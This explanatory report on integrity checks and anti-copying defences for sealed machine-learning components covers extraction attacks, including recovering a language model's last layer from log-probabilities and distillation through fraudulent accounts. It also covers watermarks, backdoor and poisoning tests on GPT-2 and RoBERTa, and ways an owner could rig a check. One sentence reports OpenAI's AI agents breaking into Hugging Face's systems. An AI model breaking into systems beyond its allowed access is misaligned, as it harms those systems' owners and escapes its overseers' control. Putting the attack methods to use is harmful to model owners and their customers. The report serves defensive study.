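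Training a lookalike on the component's answers is therefore a more realistic way for a customer to copy it than recovering its weights. Training the lookalike doesn't require knowledge of the architecture or extreme precision, but it does require suitable photographs, which a firm that makes skin scanners is likely to have.

### The last layer of a language model

Services that return more than labels reveal more about their models. Many language-model services have offered log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used these values to recover the last layer of commercial OpenAI models.

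The attack relies on a mismatch in size. A language model may choose among 50,000 tokens, but it calculates their scores from a much shorter list of numbers h, perhaps 1,000 long, by multiplying that list by a large table of weights W:

z = Wh.

Every list of 50,000 scores is therefore a mixture of the same 1,000 columns of W. If the attacker collects the scores for 2,000 prompts, only 1,000 of the lists will be independent, and the rest will be combinations of those. By counting the independent lists, the attacker learns the length of h, known as the model's width. The attacker can also recover W from the lists, apart from an unknown mixing of its columns.

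OpenAI's service returned log-probabilities for only a few top tokens, but it also let customers raise the score of any token. By raising different tokens in turn, the researchers could work out all the scores. For less than $20, they recovered the last layers of two older models, ada and babbage, and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost less than $2,000. A slower version of the attack needed no log-probabilities. It raised a token's score until that token became the model's top answer, which amounts to searching for a boundary point.

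After the researchers privately warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their services to make the attack harder. These changes restrict what customers can request but don't change the underlying arithmetic, so any service that returns full scores for enough prompts will still reveal the model's width and last layer. The method can't recover the earlier layers, because they don't produce their results by a single multiplication.

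This affects what an owner should put into a test set. Bai and colleagues recorded which fifty tokens were most likely for each prompt, and did not need to hand over scores. Had they recorded the full scores for all 500 prompts, a user could have discovered the width of any model narrower than 500. The user could not have discovered a width of 4,096, but would still have learned something about that model's last layer. The scanner firm's classifier is not exposed to this attack, because it gives only two scores per photograph, and these cannot reveal the width of a much wider layer.

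### Noise near the boundary

An owner can also make the boundary harder to find. *BDPL*, a defence that Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2019, adds random errors to the answers for inputs within a chosen distance of the boundary and leaves other answers unchanged. Most customers rarely send such inputs, so they notice little, but copyists and integrity checks both depend on these inputs.

Suppose the component gives the wrong label 20% of the time inside this zone. A copyist's binary search of 20 queries might make its last ten queries there, and the chance that all ten answers are right is 11%. The copyist can repeat each of those ten queries 77 times and take the majority answer. This reduces the chance that any given majority is wrong to less than one in a million, by the standard bound that Carlini and colleagues used in 2025 to assess their votes on signs. The search then takes 780 queries.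 Finding the 3,072 boundary points of a linear image model, which took ten minutes without noise, would take nearly seven hours.

The noise would also disrupt a simple integrity check. If the user runs five boundary tests once each on an unaltered model, there is a 67% chance that at least one gives the wrong label and the user raises a false alarm. The scanner firm could fix this as the copyist does, by running each test 77 times, which takes 385 queries, or about four seconds. The noise is therefore a much greater burden to a copyist, who has thousands of points to find, than to a user with five to check.

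Repeating a test is a bigger problem when the model runs on someone else's servers. Each PublicCheck test works only once, and a user who sent the same image 77 times would show the host which inputs were tests. Random errors would therefore make single-use checks of a hosted model unreliable, unless the user bought enough different tests to tell tampering from noise.

The owner could avoid this by making the errors permanent, so that a given image always gets the same answer. A secret key built into the component could determine which images get wrong answers. The owner would record the component's answers, errors included, so an unaltered model would always pass. If tampering changed the true label of a test image that stayed inside the zone, the answer would change too.

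Permanent errors make copying harder because repeating a query no longer helps. The copyist would have to send slightly different images and take the majority answer. If the model accepts arbitrary numbers as inputs, these images could be almost identical. With ordinary photographs, even the smallest change may be too large for the precision the copyist needs. Permanent errors would also help the check, because a tamperer who removed the defence would change the answer to every test that had been deliberately wrong. With five tests and a 20% error rate, the user would notice this 67% of the time.

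These figures come from arithmetic, not an experiment. Nobody appears to have run a boundary-based integrity check on a model protected in this way. In the noisy zone, a deliberate error can hide a changed label by cancelling it, but real tampering would also push some test images out of that zone.

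## Checks that require changing the model

An owner who plants permanent errors near the decision boundary changes the model to protect it. Several integrity checks also do this by having the owner hide a mark in the weights or train the model to give secret answers, which a checker later looks for. How much the owner reveals depends mainly on what the checker needs to find them.

### A watermark in the last byte

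A fragile watermark is a mark that should break if the weights are later changed. NeuNAC, which Botta, Cavagnino and Esposito published in 2021, embeds one in the least significant digits of the weights. The survey *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (2023) describes NeuNAC's steps.

A weight in the common 32-bit format takes up four bytes. The first three hold its sign, its rough size and its leading digits. The last byte matters so little that a weight of 0.5 stays between 0.5 and about 0.500015 whatever the owner writes there.

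The owner divides the weights into groups of 16 and builds a list of 32 numbers for each group. Sixteen are short hashes, each computed from the first three bytes of one weight, and the other 16 are the weights' last bytes. The owner then applies a Karhunen–Loève transform, which rewrites the list as a mixture of fixed patterns and gives each pattern a coefficient. The patterns are the secret key. The owner uses a genetic algorithm, a kind of trial-and-error search, to search for the smallest changes to the last bytes that make the coefficients encode part of the watermark. The hashes don't depend on the last bytes, so these changes don't affect them.

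Take a list of only four numbers, with hashes 17 and 200, last bytes 90 and 41, and the secret pattern (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5). The coefficient is

0.5 × (17 + 200 + 90 − 41) = 133.

Suppose an even coefficient stands for 0, an odd one stands for 1, and the owner wants a 0. Raising 90 to 92 makes the coefficient 134. If a memory fault later changes the first weight and its hash becomes 151, the coefficient becomes 201, which is odd, and the check fails. If the new hash were 149 instead, the coefficient would be 200 and the check would pass. A single bit per group therefore misses about half of all changes, and each additional bit halves that share.

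The checker reads all the weights, rebuilds the lists, applies the secret patterns and compares the result with the watermark. A mismatch narrows the damage to 16 weights but doesn't show which of them changed.

The short hashes limit detection. One byte has only 256 possible values, so a bit flip in the first three bytes of a weight leaves its hash unchanged about once in 256 times, assuming the hash spreads its values evenly. The list is then unchanged too, and no watermark could reveal the flip. Someone planting a trojan usually changes far more than one weight, and the chance that ten altered weights all keep their hashes is below 10⁻²⁴. *Adaptive White-Box Watermarking with Self-Mutual Check Parameters in Deep Neural Networks* (Gao, Yin and colleagues, 2023) reports that NeuNAC misses some alterations, but not how many.

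An ordinary hash of the whole file would detect practically any change to it without modifying the model. NeuNAC's main advantage over a hash is that it locates the damage.

### The cost in accuracy

Gao, Yin and colleagues also write that NeuNAC lowers a model's accuracy, but again don't say by how much. According to *TrustSeed* (Alsharkawy, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), NeuNAC's inventors accepted the loss because a classifier's last steps hide small errors. The same errors could do more harm in a model that writes text.

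Two related watermarks give some idea of the scale. Both overwrite the lowest bits of every weight, and Gao, Yin and colleagues tested both on networks of 18 and 50 layers that classify CIFAR-10 photographs:

| Bits overwritten per weight | Largest change to a weight | Accuracy, 18 layers | Accuracy, 50 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 71.89% | 73.93% |
| 12 | 0.05% | 71.88% | 73.62% |
| 20 | 12.5% | 64.16% | 58.27% |

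NeuNAC overwrites at most eight bits of a weight, which changes it by no more than 0.003%. Any loss of accuracy in similar classifiers is therefore probably very small.

Gao, Yin and colleagues designed the 20-bit watermark themselves. It stores a protected copy of each weight's most important bits in a neighbouring weight, so the owner can repair a model after an attacker has changed up to a fifth of its weights. To recover the lost accuracy, they used training to adjust one more bit of each weight, which raised the 50-layer network's accuracy to 74.01%. That figure is probably too high, because their procedure kept the adjustments that raised accuracy on the test images.

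A reversible watermark avoids lasting loss. In a method by Guan and colleagues that the survey describes, the checker erases the mark to restore the original weights exactly, then compares their hash with the original model's.

### Who reads the weights and holds the key

The scanner firm couldn't use any of these watermarks, because its component is sealed. If the owner unsealed it, the firm would have the whole model and wouldn't need an extraction attack. Giving the firm the key would also be a problem, because anyone with the key can alter the weights and then rewrite the last bytes to match. *DeepiSign* (2021), which hides a secret and its hash in the weights and later compares the two, also needs access to the weights.

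*Neural Network Watermarking*, from the standards body MPAI, avoids the problem by having the owner do the checking. The owner sends marked copies to customers and can still test them afterward. The scanner firm would have to return the component or let the owner read it remotely, and then trust the owner's verdict. For an owner testing a hosted model, asking the host for the weights is no more reliable than asking for their hash.

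### A fingerprint for each device

*DeepAttest* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) moved the checker into the device so that hardware makers could stop customers from running unapproved models. The method gives each device's copy of the model its own fingerprint and checks that fingerprint inside a secure enclave, a protected part of the processor that hides its data from other programs.

The maker first gives the device a random code, 31 bits long in the experiments. It turns the code into a target vector

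f = Σ bᵢuᵢ,

where bᵢ is +1 if the code's i-th bit is one and −1 if it is zero, and the uᵢ are secret directions at right angles to each other. The maker then picks a layer and averages its weights over the layer's outputs, which gives a shorter list w. Finally, it trains the model for five more passes through the data, using the loss

L = L₀ + γ · MSE(f, Xw).

Here L₀ is the ordinary training loss, X is a secret table of random numbers, MSE is the mean squared difference, and γ, set to 0.1, controls how strongly training pushes the weights towards the fingerprint.

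If the two-bit code is (1, 0) and the directions are u₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and u₂ = (−0.8, 0.6), the target for Xw is u₁ − u₂ = (1.4, 0.2). To read the code, the enclave computes Xw and takes its dot product with each direction. If the training worked perfectly, the results are 1 and −1, which stand for the bits 1 and 0. If tampering moves Xw to (0.9, 0.2), the first result drops to 0.7, below the threshold of 0.85. The first bit then reads as 0, and one wrong bit is enough for the device to stop the model.

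The enclave runs this check when the model starts, when the operating system detects a change in the model's memory, and at regular intervals. On four image classifiers, the fingerprint changed accuracy by between −0.08 and +0.18 percentage points. With one check per 100 images, running the model took on average 7.2% longer on an Intel processor and 4.4% longer on a simulated graphics processor. *Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Systems via Hardware/Software Co-design* (2023), a later article by the same group, reports delays of 0.7% and 1.9% for the two larger models. Running a model entirely inside the enclave took about 12 times as long as running it unprotected.

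The check adds little overhead partly because it covers so few weights. Only 10% to 13% of each model's weights carried the fingerprint, and a bit flip anywhere else doesn't affect the fingerprint. Chen, Fu and colleagues shuffle the weights in memory so that an attacker can't tell which are marked. They chose the marked share so that someone who overwrites more than 4% of the memory at random should escape detection at most 10% of the time. Their test with random noise altered only the marked layer, so it doesn't show how well the check protects the other layers. Alsharkawy and colleagues conclude that *DeepAttest* can't guarantee integrity. The check also misses changes that cancel out in the averaging. If an attacker raises one weight by 0.1 and lowers another in the same average by 0.1, w and the fingerprint stay the same.

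This scheme limits disclosure much better than NeuNAC does. The scanner firm would learn only whether the component had passed. If the firm also had the key, it could infer part of the model's structure, because X has one column for each number in w. A layer with 3-by-3 filters and 64 input channels, for example, needs 576 columns. The enclave hides the key, but the model's weights sit in ordinary memory, so a firm that could read its scanner's memory would find them, although shuffled. According to the 2023 article, an attack that leaks data from the enclave could also expose the fingerprint and help someone forge it.

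### Training a model to give secret answers

The owner can also put the mark in the model's answers, where a checker can find it without seeing any weights. To do this, the owner collects a trigger set, such as a hundred abstract drawings, gives each one a random label, and trains the model on these along with the real data until it has memorised them. *Don't Forget to Sign the Gradients!* (Aramoon, Chen and Qu, 2021) describes versions that use photographs from an unrelated collection, or ordinary images with a sticker, some text or random noise added. An unmarked model with ten classes would match 20 random labels by luck once in 10²⁰ attempts, and one with two classes, like the lesion classifier, about once in a million.

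Most owners who use trigger sets want to prove ownership. A thief is likely to retrain or compress a stolen model, so the designers try to make the secret answers survive such changes. An integrity check instead needs answers that change when the model is altered. If someone planted a trojan in the lesion classifier, the model would probably still give every secret answer in a durable trigger set, and the firm would wrongly conclude that nobody had touched it.

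Other designers deliberately make the answers fragile. *Fragile Neural Network Watermarking with Trigger Image Set* (2021) generates the triggers from a secret key and trains the model so that tampering changes its answers to them. *Trigger-Based Fragile Model Watermarking for Image Transformation Networks* (2024) extends the idea to networks that produce images. *Neural network fragile watermarking with no model performance degradation* (2022) leaves the protected model unchanged and trains a second network to generate sensitive inputs, so it is more like the boundary tests described earlier.

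A trigger set is no longer secret once it has been shown to a checker. A thief who sees the triggers can retrain the model to give them ordinary labels. *ZKROWNN* (Sheybani, Ghodsi and colleagues, 2023) points out that this makes lawsuits awkward, because the owner may have to show its evidence to several parties. In an integrity check, a tamperer who obtains the triggers can alter the model and then retrain it until it gives the secret answers again.

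Triggers with random labels reveal little about how the model works. Because the owner chose the labels arbitrarily, they don't help a copyist find the boundary between benign and malignant moles. But some schemes disclose private data. DeepSigns, the watermark that *ZKROWNN* builds on, uses about 1% of the training images as triggers, and for the lesion classifier those would be photographs of patients.

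Memorised false answers are also a form of backdoor. The maker of a medical classifier might find it hard to explain to a regulator why it trained the product to misdiagnose a hundred images, even if no patient's photograph will ever resemble them.

### Proving a mark without showing it

A trigger set is weak evidence unless the owner can show it chose the triggers in advance. According to the survey, a thief can search for inputs to which the model already gives suitable answers and present them as its own trigger set. *Extending Null Embedding for Deep Neural Network (DNN)* (2025) describes a scheme that makes this harder. The owner digitally signs a text that includes the date, and a hash of the signature determines the pattern to embed and its position in the image. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (2025) similarly uses a hash of a secret key to choose which weights to mark, so a forger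 can't work backwards from the mark it wants to a key.

A commitment limits how many triggers the owner has to reveal. When licensing the model, the owner publishes a hash of each trigger combined with a random number. The hashes reveal nothing useful, but they prevent the owner from changing the triggers later. In a dispute, the owner reveals only some of the triggers and their random numbers, and the other side recomputes the hashes. With 100 triggers and 20 per check, the owner of a two-class model could prove its claim five times before running out.

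Sheybani and colleagues keep the triggers secret by using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The owner first trains the model so that the average activity of one layer on the secret images encodes a string of bits, the watermark. To prove that a suspect model contains the watermark, the owner runs the secret images through it up to that layer and averages the results into a list μ. The owner then multiplies μ by a secret table A, turns each number in the result into a bit, and counts how many bits differ from the watermark. The proof shows that the owner did this calculation correctly and that the number of differing bits was below an agreed limit.

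The images, the watermark, the table and the position of the layer stay secret. At best, a proof took 11 seconds to make and a millisecond to check. It is 128 bytes long, and the owner can show the same proof to any number of people. In the tests, the mark was in the first hidden layer. Proving a mark in a deeper layer would take longer.

In *ZKROWNN*, Sheybani and colleagues list the model among the public values, although *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) describes the method as revealing nothing about the model beyond the truth of the claim. That may be acceptable when the owner accuses someone of publishing a stolen copy, but a sealed component would have to be opened before the check. Other proofs hide the weights too, though some require redesigning the network.

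*ZKROWNN* also assumes that the owner is honest. A dishonest claimant could take any model, compute μ for any images, and set each column of A to μ for a one or −μ for a zero. Every bit would then come out as intended, and nobody would notice because A is secret. The owner could rule this out by committing to A before releasing the model. Even then, the proof would show only who owns the model, and a tampered lesion classifier could pass because DeepSigns marks survive retraining and compression.

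### Random changes at the moment of checking

Alsharkawy and colleagues designed TrustSeed for owners who want to remotely check language models they have deployed on small devices, such as a chatbot in a shop. Each check temporarily changes the model slightly, because a tamperer with a clean copy could otherwise work out the right answers to expected tests in advance.

The owner's server sends the device a random token and a random seed, which only the device's enclave can read. The enclave uses the seed to pick several hundred weights and changes each one in proportion to its current value. The device then runs the token through the changed model once. The enclave hashes the output of the last hidden layer together with the final probabilities, signs the hash and sends it back. Meanwhile, the server makes the same changes to its own clean copy, runs the token through it and compares the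 hashes. The device then undoes the changes.

Proportional changes can't accidentally undo the tampering. If an attacker has raised a weight from 0.5 to 0.6 and the seed increases the weight by 10%, the device ends up with 0.66 and the server with 0.55.

Alsharkawy and colleagues measured unpredictability by the share of output bits that differ from the unchanged model's, which would be 50% if the outputs were unrelated. Changing 100 weights flipped about 25% of the bits, and changing 700 flipped about 30%. Changing more than that made little difference. The output is not completely random, but a forger would still have to get hundreds of numbers exactly right. An attacker could instead copy the changed weights into a clean model and run that, so the server also sets a time limit, which the researchers expect such an attacker to miss.

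TrustSeed caught every deliberate attack in the experiments. These included poisoned versions of two small language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2 Medium, and a backdoor that altered only 2% of the weights in the larger GPT-2 XL. Others flipped the bits that would do the most damage, such as three flips that cut RoBERTa's accuracy from 94% to 50%. TrustSeed detected a single random bit flip only about 70% of the time and needed seven flips to reach 100%, although the paper's abstract describes detection of single-bit changes as reliable.

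One possible reason for the misses is that a language model stores a separate list of weights for each token it can read, and a test with one token uses only one of those lists. In the smaller of RoBERTa's two standard versions, these lists make up almost a third of the weights, which would fit a miss rate of 30%. The explanation works less well for GPT-2, because it also uses all the lists to score possible next tokens.

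The paper reports no false-alarm rate. Comparing hashes requires the device and the server to get exactly the same numbers, so a difference in how their processors round could make a device fail even if its model is intact. But the check is faster than hashing the whole model, which took between 7 and 127 times as long, depending on the model and the hardware.

The server must hold a complete, unaltered copy of the model. Alsharkawy and colleagues see no risk of extraction in this, because in their setting the owner does the checking. The scanner firm could not do the checking without receiving the weights the owner wants to hide. The owner would have to run a checking service for as long as the scanners were in use, and every scanner would need a suitable enclave.

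### What each method would cost the owner

The lesion classifier's owner would face quite different demands depending on the method:

| Method | Lasting change to the model | What the scanner firm would need to run the check itself |
|---|---|---|
| NeuNAC | new last bytes throughout the weights | all the weights and the key |
| *DeepAttest* | further training for each device | only the enclave's verdict |
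| Fragile trigger set | training on false answers | the triggers |
| *ZKROWNN* (ownership only) | training on a hidden mark | all the weights and a short proof |
| TrustSeed | none | a complete clean copy |

Training a model to carry a mark takes effort and some computing time, but the firm learns nothing about the model from the training itself. The leak comes from the access the checker needs. If the firm does the checking, NeuNAC, *ZKROWNN* and TrustSeed expose the whole model. A trigger set exposes only the planted answers, provided the triggers aren't private training images.

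Any lasting change to a model can also affect its certification. If an evaluation holds only for the exact version tested, as Ferrara argued about compressed models, tests of the unmarked classifier don't automatically cover the marked one. An owner can avoid paying for the tests twice by adding the mark before testing. This is harder with *DeepAttest*, because every device gets its own weights. A maker of 1,000 scanners would have 1,000 slightly different classifiers and would have to persuade the regulator that testing a few was enough. NeuNAC's tiny changes should be easier to defend, and a reversible watermark lets the owner restore the certified weights exactly.

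An owner who wants to combine a mark with boundary tests has to add the mark first. Otherwise the mark could change the model's answers to the most sensitive test cases, and the scanner firm's first check would report tampering.

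## Why owners hold back

Paul and Zuzak designed Michscan for users whose suppliers won't help with a check. They argue that an owner may refuse to make test cases or modify its model for fear of leaking how the model works. They add that an owner who does help could rig the check to hide its own changes to the model.

Paul and Zuzak assert both points without measuring either. To support the first, they cite a paper on watermarking circuit designs and work by He and colleagues on sensitive samples. Both are technical proposals, not studies of suppliers. They also list the protections on five commercial AI services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. All five services give customers only black-box access, and the protections (signed model files, access controls, audit trails and the like) mainly apply before a model goes into use. Paul and Zuzak see a gap in checking models while they run.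 That gap could exist because owners are reluctant or because customers never asked for a check.

### What an owner might lose

The most obvious loss is the model itself. The lesion classifier's maker had to collect photographs and pay doctors to label them. A competitor with a good copy could skip both steps, although it would still need its own authorization to sell a medical device.

Test cases might also help someone fool the model. The two-measurement classifier returns "malignant" when width plus irregularity exceeds 10, so it classifies a mole measuring 5 and 4.8 as benign. Anyone who knows this mole lies near the boundary knows that adding 0.3 to its irregularity will change the result to "malignant". The scanner firm has no reason to fool its own scanner, but a clinic that earns money by removing moles might, and the firm could leak the tests. The risk is greater for a face-recognition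 lock, where the person being checked may want a wrong answer.

The third concern is legal. An owner who gave tests to customers without any conditions could weaken its trade secret claim to whatever the tests reveal. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, explains that information counts as a trade secret only if the firm keeps it secret, for example through security measures and confidentiality agreements, and the secrecy makes it commercially valuable. Weights, architecture, training data and even knowledge of what didn't work can all qualify. Having customers sign a confidentiality agreement would largely solve this problem.

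Finally, a check creates work and possibly liability. The owner has to make new tests for every version, keep the old versions for years and investigate false alarms. If a scanner passes the check and then misses a melanoma because of an alteration the tests didn't catch, a lawyer may ask why the owner supplied tests that miss one alteration in twenty. An owner could refuse for these reasons even if the tests leaked nothing.

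### A decision with invented numbers

Suppose the scanner contract would earn the owner $200,000, and a copy in a competitor's hands would cost it $5 million. The owner estimates a 2% chance of such a copy even if it sells the component without any tests, because the firm can still query the component. Preparing and supporting a check would cost $20,000. These figures are made up, and real ones could be very different.

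Write V for the profit, c for the cost of the check, L for the loss from a copy, p for the ordinary chance of copying and q for the extra chance that the tests create. The expected gain from a sale with a check is

V − c − (p + q)L.

| Owner's choice | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| No sale | $0 |
| Sale without a check | $100,000 |
| Sale with a check, if the tests add 0.5 percentage points to the risk | $55,000 |
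| Sale with a check, if the tests add 3 percentage points | −$70,000 |

If the firm won't buy without a check, the owner should agree to one as long as the tests add less than 1.6 percentage points to the risk. But agreeing costs the owner $45,000 on average, even with the smaller risk, and earns it nothing if the firm would buy anyway. An owner may therefore refuse a customer with little bargaining power even when the leak is small.

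The potential loss also grows with the size of the market, because a copy threatens the owner's sales to every customer, while the profit in this calculation comes from only one. If a copy would cost the owner only $500,000, the owner could accept up to 34 extra percentage points of risk of copying before losing money on the contract.

Nobody appears to have measured q for a real product. The earlier calculations suggest that a few boundary tests save a customer with unlimited queries very little work, so q is probably small. But an owner who hasn't done those calculations may prefer to assume the worst and therefore turn down a profitable sale.

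### How an owner could rig the check

Suppose the owner sends out an update that no regulator has reviewed. The update raises the classifier's weight on width from 1 to 1.1, and the owner wants to hide the change from the scanner firm.

The easiest way for the owner to pass the check is to compute the expected answers from the updated model. The mole measuring 5 and 4.8, originally labelled benign, goes into the test set as malignant. The scanner also classifies it as malignant, so the check passes. This works only if the owner supplies the tests after the update. The firm can prevent it by getting the tests, or at least a hash of them, on the day of delivery, so that the owner can't change them later.

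An owner who is already planning the update can choose tests whose results it won't change. Moles measuring (2, 2) and (8, 8) get the same labels before and after. The firm could spot such weak tests by measuring how far each point has to move before its label flips. But the mole at (0.1, 9.8) from the earlier example is next to the boundary and still keeps its label after the update. An owner who knows what it wants to hide can pick points like this, and the firm would have no easy way to tell.

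The firm's best protection is to add its own tests, which it can make at delivery by blending photographs. PublicCheck's server would also help because it makes the tests itself, but the owner has to trust the server with training data. A third party that only passes on the owner's tests, as Bai and colleagues proposed, would not help.

I know of no documented case of an owner rigging an integrity test. Hosts and resellers made the substitutions described earlier, but those cases show that some companies will quietly supply a different model to save money.

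### What owners do about copying

The evidence that owners fear copying is much better. It comes from disputes over distillation, in which one developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's stronger model. OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of this in 2025, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). OpenAI repeated the charge in a February 2026 letter to a committee of the US House of Representatives. The letter, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, describes outside routing services that get around OpenAI's access restrictions.

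Later that month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, and said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, the company redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic argued that distillation let competitors acquire capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them.

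The accusers have a commercial interest in their claims. Computer Weekly points out that others accuse the same American companies of training on data they had no permission to use, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* treats how much the Chinese companies actually benefit as an open question. But an owner can fear copying whether or not it works well, and these owners have spent money to prevent it. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported early evidence that new defences had cut the data harvested by 90% to 99%.

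The alleged copyists used ordinary questions rather than integrity tests. They had 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and the average account held about 670 exchanges, more than the 500 prompts in the largest test set described earlier. A language-model owner who withheld 500 test prompts would hardly slow a campaign of that size. Each test prompt might carry more information than an ordinary question, but it would need to carry thousands of times more to matter.

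Some defences against copying also conflict with integrity checks. In June, Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's plan to enforce its ban on using Claude to develop competing models. For its new Fable 5 model, the company would make some answers less useful without telling users, by modifying prompts or adjusting the model itself. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. A customer whose test prompt set off one of these safeguards might see an unexpected answer and conclude that someone had tampered with the model. An owner who secretly changes a model's answers therefore has a reason to discourage precise checks, even if those checks reveal nothing about the weights.

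### The dispute over access to OpenAI

There appears to be no public record of a supplier refusing to provide integrity tests. The closest case is an argument about how much OpenAI should let outside safety evaluators see. Those evaluators look for dangerous behaviour rather than checking whether a model has changed, but their access raises the same worry about disclosure.

In summer 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, but critics said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the terms fell well short of the promise. For example, no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

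One of the four, Apollo Research, is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. The agreement shows how an owner tries to limit a leak. The evaluators work on OpenAI's computers and may discuss confidential matters only with approved staff, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

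Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from what it publishes, including evidence for its conclusions. Apollo may explain how the removals affect those conclusions. It can't publish something an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

In early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI was not giving Apollo the access it had promised. He wrote that the company had narrowed the evaluation to part of one model's training. OpenAI's Mark Chen replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial offer, that the offer covered the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) so far, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae reports that neither side identified a specific request OpenAI had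 refused, so the dispute doesn't establish that OpenAI withheld access for fear of leaks.

The evidence that OpenAI held back is a little clearer for METR, another of the four evaluators. In a footnote that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI acknowledged that its agreement with METR was narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. OpenAI gives no reason for the narrower agreement in the footnote as quoted.

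At the same time, OpenAI agreed to show outsiders very sensitive material. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering source code, training data and intermediate versions of models, depending on what each evaluation needs. A few hundred test cases would reveal far less. However, OpenAI chose the evaluators, and none of them sells a competing chatbot. An owner may care more about who receives the information than about how much they receive. If so, the lesion classifier's maker might well refuse to give tests to the scanner firm but agree to give them to a testing laboratory.

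### Telling one reason from another

An owner who refuses will probably cite intellectual property whatever the real reason, because it is a respectable explanation that outsiders can rarely disprove. Hattingh describes the same problem in transparency laws, where the definition of a trade secret is so broad that a firm can often apply it to something it wants to hide for less valid reasons, and usually only a court can settle the question. Companies have claimed trade secrecy for the chemicals used in fracking, the ingredients of cigarettes and the diversity of their workforce.

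The scanner firm could learn something about the owner's motives by asking for help that leaks almost nothing. It could blend photographs to find boundary points on its own component, and ask the owner only for the original model's labels. Suppose somebody has raised the weight on width to 1.1. The firm finds that a mole 5 wide turns malignant at an irregularity of 4.5, and sends the owner the mole (5, 4.51). The original classifier adds 5 and 4.51, gets 9.51 and returns "benign". The scanner's component returns "malignant", and the mismatch reveals the alteration.

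The owner has disclosed one label, which the firm could have got from the component before it was altered. An owner who refuses to disclose even this can't convincingly blame the risk of copying. The owner may not want to do the work, may no longer have the original model, or may fear what the check will find. The procedure doesn't protect the firm if the owner altered the component, because the owner can then answer from the altered version.

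### What a contract can cover

Owners already license secrets to customers they don't fully trust, and the usual tool is a contract. The scanner firm could promise to keep the tests confidential, use them only for checking and pay damages if it copies the model. In the invented example, the owner would lose $70,000 on average if tests added three percentage points to the risk of copying. Suppose the contract sets damages of $3 million and the owner expects to prove copying half the time. With a total risk of 5%, the clause is worth

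0.05 × 0.5 × $3,000,000 = $75,000,

which turns the expected loss into a gain of $5,000. The threat of damages should also make copying less likely in the first place.

A contract protects an owner who licenses a component to a few known manufacturers much better than one who sells access to anybody with a credit card. Anthropic's terms of service prohibited what it accuses the three Chinese companies of doing, but the people using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts broke those terms anyway. They hid their identities, and the accounts' alleged owners were in another country. The scanner firm signs under its own name and has a product that a court could take off the market.

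Secrecy also hurts customers. When nobody may examine a product, an owner can hide that it is worse than advertised, and customers can't tell that owner from one with a valuable secret. If customers began to pay more for components that came with a check, owners with nothing to hide would have a reason to offer one.

### When a government requires access

A regulator could require owners to give access. Academics have argued for such a requirement for audits in general, but they disagree about how deep the access should go. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, and that it carries fewer risks than deeper access. It also says that black-box results are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice. That is true only if the host uses the same model to answer auditors and customers, which can't be assumed in an integrity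 check.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues for giving auditors more access to models. With the weights, an auditor can use gradients to search for harmful inputs, study how the model reaches its answers, and retrain it slightly to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show. The paper also recommends telling auditors how the developer built the model, and discusses technical, physical and legal safeguards against leaks. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-author, runs Apollo Research, which benefits if companies have to admit evaluators, though the technical argument doesn't depend on that.

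An auditor with the weights wouldn't need test cases to check integrity. It could compare the weights with a reference copy and tell the customer only whether they matched. The owner would have to trust one auditor instead of every customer.

By December 2026, this kind of access was under discussion in Washington for the most advanced models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER acts would rely on independent organisations. In an outline for legislation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for evaluators with employee-like access, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. None of these proposals is law, and they concern frontier developers, so they would not affect the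 maker of a lesion classifier.

Any such law has to specify what the evaluators must keep secret. Anthropic has proposed transparency rules under which a company could remove trade secrets from its published safety documents if it briefly identified each removal. Hattingh criticised four state bills from 2025 for allowing similar redactions without a procedure for challenging them. He suggested that the state attorney general review the redactions, and that companies lose the exemption where the public needs the information to understand a catastrophic risk.

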